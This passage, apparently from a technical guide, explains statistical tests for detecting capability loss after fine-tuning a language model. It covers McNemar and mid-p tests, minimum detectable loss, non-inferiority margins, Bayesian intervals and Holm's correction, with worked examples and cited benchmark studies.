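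Finally, the loss may be worth accepting. The winning deception method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's safety scores and perfect scores, and a developer might accept somewhat worse instruction following in exchange. To decide, the developer needs an estimate of the loss, which a pass under the overlap rule doesn't provide. At a discordance rate of 25%, an observed 10-point drop on 200 questions is compatible with a true loss of about 3 to 17 points.

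## What small evaluation sets can and cannot show

McNemar's test finds smaller losses than the overlap rule does, but on 200 questions it still misses most losses of 2 or 3 percentage points. Evaluation sets of this size are common. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that developers increasingly test models on specialised questions written by experts, which cost so much that a benchmark may contain only tens or hundreds of them. One of its examples is CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Before using such a set, a developer should work out the smallest loss it could reliably detect.

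### The minimum detectable loss

A one-sided 5% test flags a model when the observed drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The observed drop varies around the true loss, and 20% of the time it falls short of it by more than 0.842 standard errors. For the test to flag a model 80% of the time, the true loss must therefore be at least 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, standard errors. This is the *minimum detectable loss*, the smallest true loss that the test flags with 80% power:

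minimum detectable loss = 2.49 × √(d/N)

| Questions | d = 5% | d = 12% | d = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.9 points* | 12.2 points* | 17.6 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points* | 8.6 points | 12.4 points |
| 200 | 3.9 points | 6.1 points | 8.8 points |
| 500 | 2.5 points | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 12,000 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

*\* Larger than the discordance rate, so no such loss can occur.*

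The values with asterisks are impossible because a true loss can't be larger than the discordance rate. If the models disagree on 5% of questions and every disagreement is a loss, accuracy falls by 5 points. The formula gives an attainable loss only when the expected number of disagreements, N × d, is at least 6.2. Below that, the test cannot reach 80% power even if every disagreement is a loss.

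The minimum detectable loss is larger than the smallest observed drop that the test flags. With 200 questions and a discordance rate of 12%, the test flags observed drops above about 4.0 points, but a true loss of 4.0 points produces a drop that large only half the time. A flagged drop also tends to overstate the true loss. If the true loss is 2 points, the test flags it only when chance makes the observed drop at least twice that size.

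According to Kübler and colleagues, the number of questions needed to detect a 0.2-point drop with 95% probability depends on the discordance rate. Their power formula gives about 135,000 questions at a rate of 5% and about 676,000 at 25%.

A developer who estimates d from harmless changes should allow for the loss itself, which adds disagreements. If harmless reshuffling changes 12% of results and damage from fine-tuning adds further losses, the minimum detectable loss on 200 questions is about 7.8 points, not the 6.1 points calculated from the 12% alone.

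### Too few disagreements to reach significance

If the models disagree on n questions and all n are losses, the exact one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. That is 6.3% for four losses and 3.1% for five, so the exact test at the 5% level can't flag any model with fewer than five disagreements.

On 50 questions with a discordance rate of 5%, the expected number of disagreements is 2.5, and the chance of five or more is only about 10%. If fine-tuning has lowered accuracy by 5 points and every disagreement is a loss, the test will still return "not significant" about 90% of the time. If the model has lost nothing, the test will return "not significant" about 99.7% of the time. Because this result is very likely in both cases, it is almost no evidence for either.

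Harder questions do not make up for a small sample. Wang suggests that people may accept very small benchmarks of agent tasks because nobody can guess the answers. Solving a famous open problem is convincing evidence even with a sample of one. But once models solve some tasks and fail others, Wang argues, the results have to meet the usual statistical standards. Hard tasks are especially unhelpful for finding regressions. If the baseline model solves 5 tasks out of 100, the exact test detects a regression only if the fine-tuned model fails all five and solves no new ones.

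### The exact test and the mid-p correction

Because losses come in whole numbers, the exact test's false alarm rate rarely reaches the 5% limit. If two equally good models disagree on ten questions, the chance of nine or more losses is 11/1,024, or 1.1%, and the chance of eight or more is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The test therefore flags only nine or ten losses, which gives a false alarm rate of 1.1%. The rate is 0.8% with seven disagreements and 3.2% with 24.

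The *mid-p* correction makes the test less strict by counting only half the probability of the result that actually occurred. For 8 losses and 2 gains, the exact p-value adds the probabilities of 8, 9 and 10 losses:

exact p = (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.055

mid-p = (22.5 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.033

The exact test passes this model and the mid-p test flags it. A one-sided mid-p value always equals the exact p-value for one more lost question, so 8 losses and 2 gains get the mid-p value that 9 losses and 2 gains would get from the exact test. The correction therefore lowers the number of losses needed by one:

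| Gained questions | Losses needed, exact test | Losses needed, mid-p test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 13 | 12 |

The mid-p test does not guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%. With exactly ten disagreements, the false alarm rate is 5.5%. But the number of disagreements varies from one evaluation to the next, and the rate is often lower for other numbers. For 50 questions at a discordance rate of 12%, the false alarm rate averaged over all possible numbers of disagreements is 3.4% for the mid-p test and 1.6% for the exact test.

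Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs of results. They calculated each error rate exactly by summing probabilities over all possible outcomes. All the tests were two-sided at the 5% level. In the table, "approximate" means McNemar's original statistic.

| Test | Mean false alarm rate | Highest false alarm rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs needed to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power |
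|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | None | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | None | 43 |
| Approximate | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% | 42 |

The last column is an average over 15 combinations of settings, so it is useful for comparing the tests but not for planning an evaluation. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test. They recommend the mid-p test, or the approximate test if a false-positive rate that is often slightly above 5% is acceptable. *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, notes that analysts often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

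The exact test is probably even more conservative for fine-tuned models than in these scenarios, because stronger agreement between paired results leaves fewer disagreements to test. Fagerland and colleagues measured this agreement by an odds ratio, the product of the two agreement counts divided by the product of losses and gains. Their scenarios went up to 10, while the ratio in the worked example with 200 questions is (126 × 50)/(14 × 10) = 45.

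Mid-p is therefore a sensible default for a few hundred questions or fewer. The exact test is useful to a developer who needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms. With thousands of disagreements, the choice between them makes no practical difference.

### Intervals on small sets

Confidence intervals that assume a normal distribution, such as the observed drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can also be misleading on small sets. The standard error is estimated from the data, so if two models agree on all 50 questions, the estimate is zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. At a discordance rate of 5%, this happens about 8% of the time. A zero-width interval leaves no room for uncertainty, yet a model that loses 5.8% of all questions of this type would have a 5% chance of losing none of the 50.

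Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals by drawing true accuracies for two models at random, simulating both models' results on 3, 10, 30 or 100 shared questions, and counting how often each kind of interval contained the true difference. With few questions, the normal and bootstrap intervals contained it much less often than they should have. Even for a single model on 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained its true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

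They recommend Bayesian methods for small sets. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each value is before the test, and combines it with the results to get a *posterior*. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability. In the simulations, Bayesian intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should at every sample size.

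The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones. However, the two kinds of paired interval performed very similarly when the two models were equally accurate, so the normal approximation's main weakness is in estimating the size of a real difference. This fits Fagerland and colleagues' finding that the approximate McNemar test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5.4%, even with small samples.

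The paper's paired Bayesian model may also be better suited to comparing unrelated models than to comparing a fine-tuned model with its baseline. Its prior for the correlation between the two models' underlying performance averages only one third. In the worked example with 200 questions, that correlation is about 0.9, and the prior assigns about a 2% probability to values above 0.9. On a few dozen questions, this prior could make the models look more different than they are.

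### A posterior for the loss

A simpler Bayesian analysis uses only the four counts of the paired table. Suppose the fine-tuned model loses 8 questions out of 100 and gains 2. A flat prior treats every combination of the four outcome rates as equally plausible, and it has the same effect as adding one imaginary question to each cell of the table. That makes 9 losses and 3 gains among 104 questions. The average and standard deviation of the posterior for the loss are then

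mean = (9 − 3)/104 = 5.8 points

standard deviation = √((12/104 − (6/104)²)/105) = 3.3 points

The 95% credible interval runs from a gain of about 0.4 points to a loss of about 12.5 points. Unlike a p-value, the posterior also gives the probability that the model has lost any accuracy, which is 96.7%, and the probability that it has lost more than 2 points, which is about 88%.

The remaining 3.3%, the probability that the model is no worse, equals the one-sided mid-p value for 8 losses and 2 gains because the two formulas are identical under this prior. If the flat prior is reasonable, a developer who misreads a one-sided mid-p value as the probability that no capability was lost therefore still has the correct Bayesian probability.

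The flat prior treats a split of 90% losses and 10% gains as just as plausible as an even split, but a developer may know from earlier fine-tunes that losses and gains usually come close to balancing. If the developer counts that experience as ten imaginary losses and ten imaginary gains, the probability that the model is no worse rises from 3% to 13%. With only ten real disagreements, the prior matters about as much as the data, so the developer should state the prior and show the result under at least one alternative.

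### Ways to detect smaller losses

The next table shows how much each change would help, starting from 200 questions, a discordance rate of 12% and a one-sided 5% test.

| Change | Minimum detectable loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 points | None |
| 800 questions instead of 200 | 3.0 points | Four times the computing, and 600 more questions |
| Four answers to each question | 3.9 points | Four times the computing |
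| 20% significance level | 4.1 points | One harmless model in five fails |
| Questions selected because their results often change | 5.0 points | Many baseline runs, and a risk of bias |

Adding questions is the most reliable method because it reduces every kind of question-level noise. But halving the minimum detectable loss takes four times as many questions, and the new questions must differ enough from the old ones. In Qiu's data from GSM-Symbolic, the template behind a maths problem explained about three quarters of the variation in a model's success rate, so generating more versions of the same problems helps little.

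A looser significance level increases power without requiring more evaluation runs. At a 10% level, the multiplier in the formula falls from 2.49 to 2.12, and at a 20% level it falls to 1.68. The 20% level gives the same power as having 2.2 times as many questions. It also reduces the number of losses the exact test needs when there are no gains from five to three. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a helpful-only model, where missed regressions matter more.

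### Several answers to each question

Asking each question K times divides the part of the variance that comes from chance in the answers by K, but leaves the part that comes from the choice of questions. The minimum detectable loss becomes

2.49 × √((data variance + prediction variance/K)/N)

With one answer per question, the two variances add up to about d. The figure of 3.9 points for four answers assumes that prediction noise accounts for four fifths of the variance, roughly what Wang found on MATH500. Ten answers per question would lower the figure to 3.2 points, but it could not fall below 2.7 however many answers were used. Using 800 different questions, each answered once, would lower it to 3.0 points with the same total of 800 answers. Repeated answers are therefore worthwhile mainly when computing is cheap and new questions are expensive. Kübler and colleagues report that in autumn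 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ran the 30 problems of a maths competition ten times each and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro once.

Wang estimates that averaging lowers the difference needed for significance on HumanEval's 164 problems from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. When Wang compared two training runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints from each run. Because each checkpoint is a slightly different model, the averaged result is evidence about the training runs, not about any single model they produced.

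Averaged scores require the paired permutation test instead of McNemar's. If 312 of 10,000 random sign flips give an average difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (312 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or 0.031. Adding one to both numbers prevents a p-value of zero and, as Kübler and colleagues explain, controls the false alarm rate for any number of questions.

This test also needs at least five questions on which the models' scores differ to give a one-sided p-value below 5%. But averaging over several attempts makes differences much more common, because a question that both models sometimes get right may show no difference on one attempt and a small difference over ten.

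Averaging measures the accuracy of a typical single attempt, but people may not rely on single attempts when they use the model. Wang warns of complications when a change affects how varied the model's answers are. For example, fine-tuning could make a model more consistent without changing its most common answer to any question, which would change its average score but not its majority-vote score.

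Partial credit, as in the TruthfulQA comparison, is another way to get more information from each question.

### Selecting questions that are likely to change

Kübler and colleagues trimmed MMLU-Pro to the questions whose result varied between baseline runs. This raised the share of questions on which the original model and a 4-bit version disagreed from 20.5% to 31.1%. At those rates, 200 questions from the trimmed set contain about as many disagreements as 300 from the full one. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, since removing 5,604 questions from 12,032 leaves 6,428, not the reported 6,807, but the gain is similar with either count.

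Selecting the questions took ten runs over the full benchmark, or about 120,000 answers. Each later test needs about 5,200 fewer answers, so the selection reduces the total only after about 23 models have been tested. On multiple-choice benchmarks, it takes only one run of the baseline model to find the answers that narrowly beat the next option, which Dutta and colleagues found were the most likely to change.

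A developer can keep a random sample of the removed questions and check it separately to help catch damage to skills the baseline model had mastered. The trimmed set also makes ordinary losses look larger, because the same net number of lost questions is a larger share of a smaller set. To estimate the loss on the full benchmark, the developer has to divide the net number of lost questions by the original number of questions. This estimate is correct only if the model's score on the removed questions didn't change.

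A subtler bias arises if the developer uses the same baseline runs both to select questions and as the baseline score. If the baseline model answers each question in a group correctly 95% of the time, about 60% of these questions will show no failure in ten runs, and the developer will remove them. The model failed at least once by chance on the remaining 40%, so its average score on them in those ten runs is 87.5%. A fine-tuned model could lose 7 points on these questions and still appear no worse. The developer can avoid this by running the baseline model again on the selected questions and comparing the fine-tuned model only with the new answers.

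## Showing that capability was kept: non-inferiority tests and the choice of margin

Finding no significant drop with McNemar's test does not show that a fine-tuned model kept its capability. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a non-significant p-value could mean either that there was no drop or that the evaluation was too small to detect one.

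Treating "no significant drop" as a pass also rewards developers for testing on fewer questions. Suppose fine-tuning has lowered a model's accuracy by 3 percentage points and the discordance rate is 12%. A one-sided test at the 5% level finds no significant drop about 14% of the time with 1,000 questions, 66% with 200 and 78% with 100.

Singh saw this pattern in a pilot study of compressed models. On 400 MMLU questions, one compressed model scored 4.25 points below its original, a significant drop. Two comparisons on 200 GSM8K questions showed no significant difference, with p-values of 0.67 and 0.88, but 25% and 22% of the outcomes had changed. At those rates, a 95% interval for the difference extends 6.5 to 7 points in each direction, so neither comparison could rule out a loss of several points.

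### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the model has lost too much. The developer chooses the margin m before seeing any results, and the null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least m. The fine-tuned model passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. In practice, the developer calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss:

upper bound = observed drop + 1.645 × √((d − observed drop²)/N)

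The model passes if this bound is below m. On a reasonably large benchmark, a model whose true loss is exactly m has about a 5% chance of passing, compared with 50% under a fixed limit. Larger losses make passing less likely.

The fixed limit is still part of this test, but the developer now subtracts an allowance for chance from it. Ignoring the small squared term, the model passes if

observed drop < m − 1.645 × √(d/N)

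The table shows what this means for a 2-point margin and a discordance rate of 12%.

| Questions | Observed result needed to pass | Pass rate if the true loss is 3 points | Pass rate if there is no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | A gain of more than 2.0 points | 2% | 20% |
| 1,000 | A drop of less than 0.2 points | 0.5% | 57% |
| 3,000 | A drop of less than 1.0 points | Below 0.1% | 94% |
| 12,000 | A drop of less than 1.5 points | Almost never | Almost always |

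With fewer than about 810 questions, the fine-tuned model has to outscore its baseline to pass. A small evaluation now makes it harder to claim that the model kept its capability, which gives developers a reason to collect more data.

### Four results at a 2-point margin

The next table applies three rules to four results. Each range is a 90% confidence interval for the loss, and its ends are the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds. Negative numbers are gains.

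| Questions | Lost | Gained | Observed drop | Range for the true loss | 2-point limit | McNemar's test (one-sided p) | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 10 | 2.0 | −2.0 to 6.0 | Pass | No significant drop (0.27) | Inconclusive |
| 12,000 | 700 | 580 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Pass | Significant drop (0.0004) | Pass, with a real loss |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 10.0 | 3.7 to 16.3 | Fail | Significant drop (0.007) | Loss larger than the margin |
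| 3,000 | 150 | 150 | 0.0 | −0.9 to 0.9 | Pass | No significant drop (0.52) | Pass |

The 2-point limit and McNemar's test each give the same verdict on the top and bottom rows. But the results on the bottom row's 3,000 questions rule out a loss of even 1 point, while those on the top row's 200 questions are consistent with a loss of 6. A developer with only the 200-question result has learned very little and should not report it as either a pass or a regression.

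In the second row, McNemar's test correctly shows that the model got worse, and the non-inferiority test correctly shows that the loss, between 0.5 and 1.5 points, is within the margin.

Kübler and colleagues tested compressed models, including a case that none of these rows covers. They did not set a margin, so the 2-point margin used here is only an illustration. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 4-bit weights, the range for the loss is 1.4 to 2.1 points, so even 25,282 questions are not enough to show whether the loss is below 2 points. The pruned model's lower bound is 2.1 points, so its loss exceeds the margin.

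Inconclusive results are common. Among the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, 7% showed that the two models were within 2 points of each other, and 23% showed a significant difference. The other 71% showed neither (the counts imply that 11 comparisons showed both). Many of these comparisons cover a single subject with few questions, so the inconclusive share would be lower for full benchmarks.

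### Non-inferiority and equivalence

An *equivalence test* checks whether the difference between two models is smaller than m in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a loss of m or more and the other to rule out a gain of m or more. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −m and m.

Suppose that, on a 1,000-question benchmark, fine-tuning makes a model lose 20 correct answers and gain 70. Its score has risen by 5 points, so with a 2-point margin it easily passes a non-inferiority test but fails an equivalence test. A developer checking whether safety training did damage has no reason to reject such a model. The same is true when a helpful-only model is tested in place of the released one, because extra capability would make the risk assessment more cautious. Equivalence testing suits claims that two models are interchangeable,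 which vendors often make about compressed models.

Authors do not use these terms consistently. *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) defines equivalence as no more than a set amount worse, which most statisticians would now call non-inferiority. The confidence level varies too. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends checking a 95% interval against the margin for both kinds of claim. For non-inferiority, that lowers the chance of passing a model that has lost exactly m from 5% to 2.5%.

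### How many questions a margin requires

Suppose fine-tuning has done no harm, and the developer wants the model to have an 80% chance of passing. The cutoff for passing, m minus 1.645 standard errors, then has to be 0.842 standard errors above zero. This gives the same multiplier as for the minimum detectable loss:

m = 2.49 × √(d/N), so N = 6.18 × d/m²

At a discordance rate of 12%, a non-inferiority test needs about 300 questions for a margin of 5 points, 1,855 for 2 points and about 7,400 for 1 point. The multiplier is the same as in the test for detecting a loss, so an evaluation large enough to detect a 2-point loss reliably is also large enough to show that a model with no true loss has lost less than 2 points.

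Singh used discordance rates from compressed models to calculate how many questions a 2-point margin requires on 11 families of benchmarks. The last column below applies the same formula to the number of questions in each benchmark, at the median discordance rate.

| Benchmark | Questions needed at the median discordance rate | Questions needed at the upper quartile | Questions available | Smallest margin they support |
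|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 749 | 1,035 | 198 (Diamond set) | 3.9 points |
| GSM8K | 1,184 | 3,068 | 1,319 | 1.9 points |
| MATH | 2,186 | 2,610 | 500 (MATH500) | 4.2 points |
| MMLU | 2,164 | 4,005 | About 14,000 | 0.8 points |

With one answer per question, a developer can't show that a fine-tuned model has lost less than 2 points on GPQA Diamond unless the original and fine-tuned models disagree unusually rarely or the fine-tuned model happens to score higher.

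Singh describes these numbers as giving 80% power for TOST, but they do so only for a one-sided test. The paper's appendix explains why the value for the significance level, 1.645, is one-sided. For power it uses 0.842, which allows for failure in only one direction. With these sample sizes, a model whose accuracy has not changed has a 20% chance of failing the test for a loss and another 20% chance of failing the test for a gain. It can't fail both, so it passes TOST only 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which gives N = 8.56 × d/m². With a discordance rate of 12% and a 2-point margin, the requirement then rises from 1,855 questions to about 2,570. The published table is correct for a non-inferiority test, which is what a capability check usually needs.

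All these figures assume no true loss. If the true loss is δ, the developer has to replace m² with (m − δ)², as Singh also points out. A model that has lost 1 point needs about 7,400 questions to have an 80% chance of passing at a 2-point margin, and one that has lost 1.5 points needs about 30,000. A developer who expects some loss should allow for it when choosing the number of questions, because otherwise the test will often be inconclusive for a model that is within the margin.

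### Small sets and Tango's score test

Like other normal intervals, the upper bound above is unreliable on small sets. If the two models agree on every question, even in a set of only ten, the bound is zero and the fine-tuned model passes at any margin. If it loses one question out of 100 and gains none, the bound is 2.6 points, so it would pass a 3-point margin on very little evidence.

Tango's score test avoids this by calculating the standard error that would apply if the true loss were exactly m. In terms of lost and gained questions, the statistic is

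z = (Nm − (b − c)) / √(N(2q − m − m²))

Here q is the most likely rate of lost questions given the data and a true loss of m. It is the larger solution of

2Nq² − (b + c + (2N + b − c)m)q + bm(1 + m) = 0

The model passes at the 5% level if z is above 1.645. If m is zero, the test is McNemar's. Solving for the m at which z equals 1.645 gives an upper bound on the loss. For one lost question out of 100, that bound is 4.4 points, compared with 2.6 without the correction. For 14 lost and 10 gained out of 200, it is 6.2 compared with 6.0, so the correction matters mainly when there are few disagreements.

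When the models never disagree, the upper bound simplifies to 2.71/(N + 2.71), which is 5.1 points for 50 questions. Even then, a developer needs at least 133 questions to pass a model at a 2-point margin.

Tango simulated several settings, with 10,000 samples in each, where a new treatment was worse than the standard one by exactly the margin, 10 points. A correct test should pass such a treatment 5% of the time. When the new treatment had losses but no gains, the simple bound passed it in about 19% of samples of 30 pairs and 9% of samples of 80. The score test passed it about 4% of the time at both sizes. The sample-size formula also slightly overestimates the chance of passing for small sets. At a discordance rate of 12%, it predicts that two equally good treatments would pass about 83% of the time with 80 pairs, but the score test passed them 77% of the time.

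### Claims of equivalence without a margin

Singh audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, taken from seven research papers, seven official model cards or blog posts, and three pieces of vendor documentation. One did not qualify because the quoted claim did not appear in the source's own words. None of the other 16 had a numerical margin declared in advance. Ten used words such as "negligible" or "matches" without a number. The other six gave a number, but it was a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

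Five of the 16 claims didn't come with enough information to check their sample size. Of the other 11, ten rested on enough questions for a 2-point margin, and using the larger multiplier for two-sided equivalence would not change that. The exception was the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, which used 1,838 questions against an estimated requirement of 2,010. A slightly lower discordance rate would have made 1,838 enough. Singh could not test whether the models would have passed, because none of the sources had released per-question results for the tasks behind its claim.

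The audit covers a small sample of compression claims, so it can't show how often developers declare margins. Language-model sessions extracted the details, and there was no second human reviewer. Singh also reports that an earlier version mistakenly used each source's largest reported drop as that source's margin, although a measured drop doesn't show how large a drop the developer would have accepted. That version counted as many as five claims as having too few questions, compared with one under a uniform 2-point margin.

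Singh proposes a reporting standard for any comparison of two similar models, including two checkpoints of one model. Developers should declare a margin, run a paired test against it, report the discordance rate next to the change in accuracy, compare the number of questions used with the number required, and release the result for every question. Nobody else can repeat the test without these results, and those for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes. Singh's own comparison of two compression methods on GSM8K used 1,000 questions, but a 2-point margin required 2,730, so Singh does not claim equivalence.

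### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds

The team that fine-tuned a model usually wants it to pass the test, and a wider margin makes that easier. Even if the team fixes the margin in advance, it can choose a wide one. It would be better for the margin to be set by the people who would be harmed by a loss of capability, such as the model's users or, for a helpful-only model, the people who have to judge how dangerous the released model is.

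*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known noise floor, rather than a round number like the 2 points used above. For a safety method, a developer could base it on how much accuracy the expected safety gain is worth. The next-best alternative can also guide the choice. If a cheaper model scores 3 points lower than the baseline, a 3-point loss would remove the reason to use the more expensive model, so the margin should be well below 3.

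A noise floor is a weaker basis for the margin. It may be reasonable to ignore losses smaller than the variation between training seeds, since another run of the same training could produce them. But if "noise" means the standard error of the benchmark, a smaller benchmark gets a wider margin, which again makes it easier for a model that has lost capability to pass when it is tested on fewer questions.

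For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the margin could depend on how close the model is to a threshold. If a helpful-only model scores 0.74 on a test where 0.80 would cause concern, a loss of 6 points could hide a problem, so the margin has to be smaller than 6 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 against a threshold of 0.80, and no margin that a developer could realistically test would be small enough to rule out a change in that result. A general benchmark can give only rough reassurance, because a 2-point loss on MMLU does not necessarily mean a 2-point loss on virology tasks.

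Researchers sometimes choose a margin only after seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changing the internal activity of language models that use software tools, reports an equivalence analysis with a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested. The paper states that the margin was chosen after the authors had inspected the main outcomes and that nobody had established 7 points as negligible, and it labels the analysis exploratory. That label is appropriate because anyone who has seen an interval can choose a margin just wide enough to contain it.

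Developers can also report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this so that the researchers don't choose the margin. For a capability check, this number is the upper bound on the loss, which is 6.0 points for the top row of the four-result table and 0.9 for the bottom row. Readers can compare it with the loss they can tolerate, whether that is 1 point or 5. But a developer deciding whether to release a model still needs a limit, and should set it before seeing the bound.

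### Does a margin license real losses?

With enough questions, a model that has certainly lost 1.9 points will pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Someone could reasonably object that passing such a model means accepting damage. Significance tests have the same problem, but it is harder to see. With 200 questions and a discordance rate of 12%, about half of all models that have lost 4 points will show "no significant drop", and no one has to defend 4 points as an acceptable loss. Critics can at least dispute a stated margin. When a model passes despite a clear loss, the developer should claim "a loss of less than 2 points" and publish the interval, because "capability preserved" would hide the loss.

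The objection is stronger when developers choose the margin to suit the number of questions they can run. With 200 questions and a discordance rate of 12%, a model that has lost no capability has an 80% chance of passing only if the margin is at least 6.1 points, so a developer may be tempted to declare 6 points acceptable. In the automated alignment research by Chen and colleagues, one winning method lost 10 points on 200 GSM8K questions. At a discordance rate of 25%, that result would pass only with a margin of nearly 16 points, which few people would accept as "preserving" capability. If a justifiable margin requires more questions than the developer can run, an honest report would give the confidence interval without claiming that capability was kept.

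Small accepted losses can also add up. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, four rounds of fine-tuning that each lower the score by 1.5 points could all pass at a 2-point margin, yet the final model would score 6 points below the original. Comparing every version with the original model prevents this.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code of Practice

European rules contain a comparison of this kind, but it guards against gains in capability. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. According to the European Commission, this part of the Code applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. One benefit of this status for them, under the text reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, is that the model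 does not need evaluation by independent outside experts.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* includes the condition that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". It gives no number for this margin, and the phrase could refer to either a small difference or statistical noise. If a developer reads it as "not significantly higher", they commit the same fallacy about gains, treating a failure to detect one as evidence that there is none. On 200 questions with a discordance rate of 12%, a model whose true score is 3 points higher would meet the condition about two-thirds of the time, and testing on fewer questions would make it easier to meet.

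The Code does require developers to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This makes the condition harder to meet, unlike a wide non-inferiority margin. A non-inferiority test in reverse would satisfy both requirements. The developer would state the largest acceptable gain and require the upper bound on the gain to be below it, so a small evaluation would make the claim harder to support.

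The Code's wording doesn't help a developer decide how much capability a fine-tuned model may lose, because a model damaged by fine-tuning scores lower and so meets the benchmark condition more easily. The Code separately requires that there be no other reasonable grounds to believe the risks have increased, but a developer who relies on a low score should also check that it reflects what the model can do.

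## Several benchmarks, many candidate models and repeated checks

The rules so far apply to a single comparison between one fine-tuned model and its baseline, on one set of questions. In practice, developers run several benchmarks, choose among many fine-tuned models and check every new version. These extra comparisons make it more likely that at least one verdict will be wrong by chance.

### Holm's correction and its price

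A model that has lost nothing has a 95% chance of passing one test at the 5% level. With three independent benchmarks, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95³, or 86%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. With ten, the chance of a false alarm rises to 40%.

The simplest remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides the 5% by the number of benchmarks, k. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer losses. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5%/k, the second with 5%/(k − 1) and so on, and flags each benchmark until a p-value exceeds its limit. Suppose three benchmarks give p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.20. The limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so Holm's correction flags the first two benchmarks, while Bonferroni's flags only the first.

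To see why this works, suppose the model has kept its capability on h of the k benchmarks. Before the first false alarm, the procedure has flagged at most the other k − h benchmarks, so its limit is at most 5%/h. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the p-values for those h benchmarks to fall below 5%/h, which happens at most 5% of the time, even if the benchmarks' results are correlated.

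The Holm correction makes the tests miss more regressions. With 200 questions per benchmark and a discordance rate of 12%, a single 5% test detects a true loss of 6.1 points 80% of the time. If that loss affects one of three benchmarks, the first Holm limit lowers the detection rate to about 64%, and the smallest loss that can be detected 80% of the time rises to 7.3 points.

Correcting for many comparisons can make it very hard for small tests to detect a loss. Mahadi and colleagues ran 36 two-sided McNemar tests on 100 legal questions each, so under Holm's correction the smallest p-value had to be at most 0.0014 to count as significant. The largest fall for their 4-billion-parameter model was from 29 correct answers to 19. Even if the model lost ten questions and gained none, the p-value would be 0.002, which could count as significant only if at least 11 other comparisons already had.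 The researchers also ran one overall test for each model size, which left only three p-values to correct.

Menezes and colleagues avoided a similar problem by enlarging their test sets. Their safety set had only 16 items for the previous generation of their model and now has 218. If a model were compared with four rivals, the first Holm limit would be 0.0125. An exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below that unless one model does better than the other on at least eight items, which is half of the old set.

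A developer screening safety methods has good reason to correct the p-values for multiple comparisons, since a false alarm can lead them to discard a useful method. For a helpful-only model, it may be better to leave the p-values uncorrected and investigate any benchmark where the model fails the test.

### When every benchmark must pass

Non-inferiority tests, by contrast, need no correction against a false pass if the developer approves a model only when it passes on every benchmark. A model that has lost as much as the margin on one benchmark has at most about a 5% chance of passing that benchmark's test, and requiring it to pass the other tests too cannot raise its chance of approval.

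Requiring a model to pass every test raises the chance of rejecting a good one. If a model with no loss has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all three to 80% requires a power of about 93% on each test. For a 2-point margin and a discordance rate of 12%, that takes about 2,900 questions per benchmark instead of 1,855.

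The developer does need a correction if it makes separate claims about whichever benchmarks pass. If the true loss equals the margin on all three, the chance that at least one passes is again 14%.

### Three ways to combine benchmarks

A developer can test all the benchmarks together for a loss on any of them, instead of giving a separate verdict on each. Kübler and colleagues propose three such tests. For benchmark i, bᵢ is the number of lost questions, cᵢ is the number of gained questions, and pᵢ is the one-sided McNemar p-value.

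The *pooled test* adds up the counts and applies McNemar's test to the totals:

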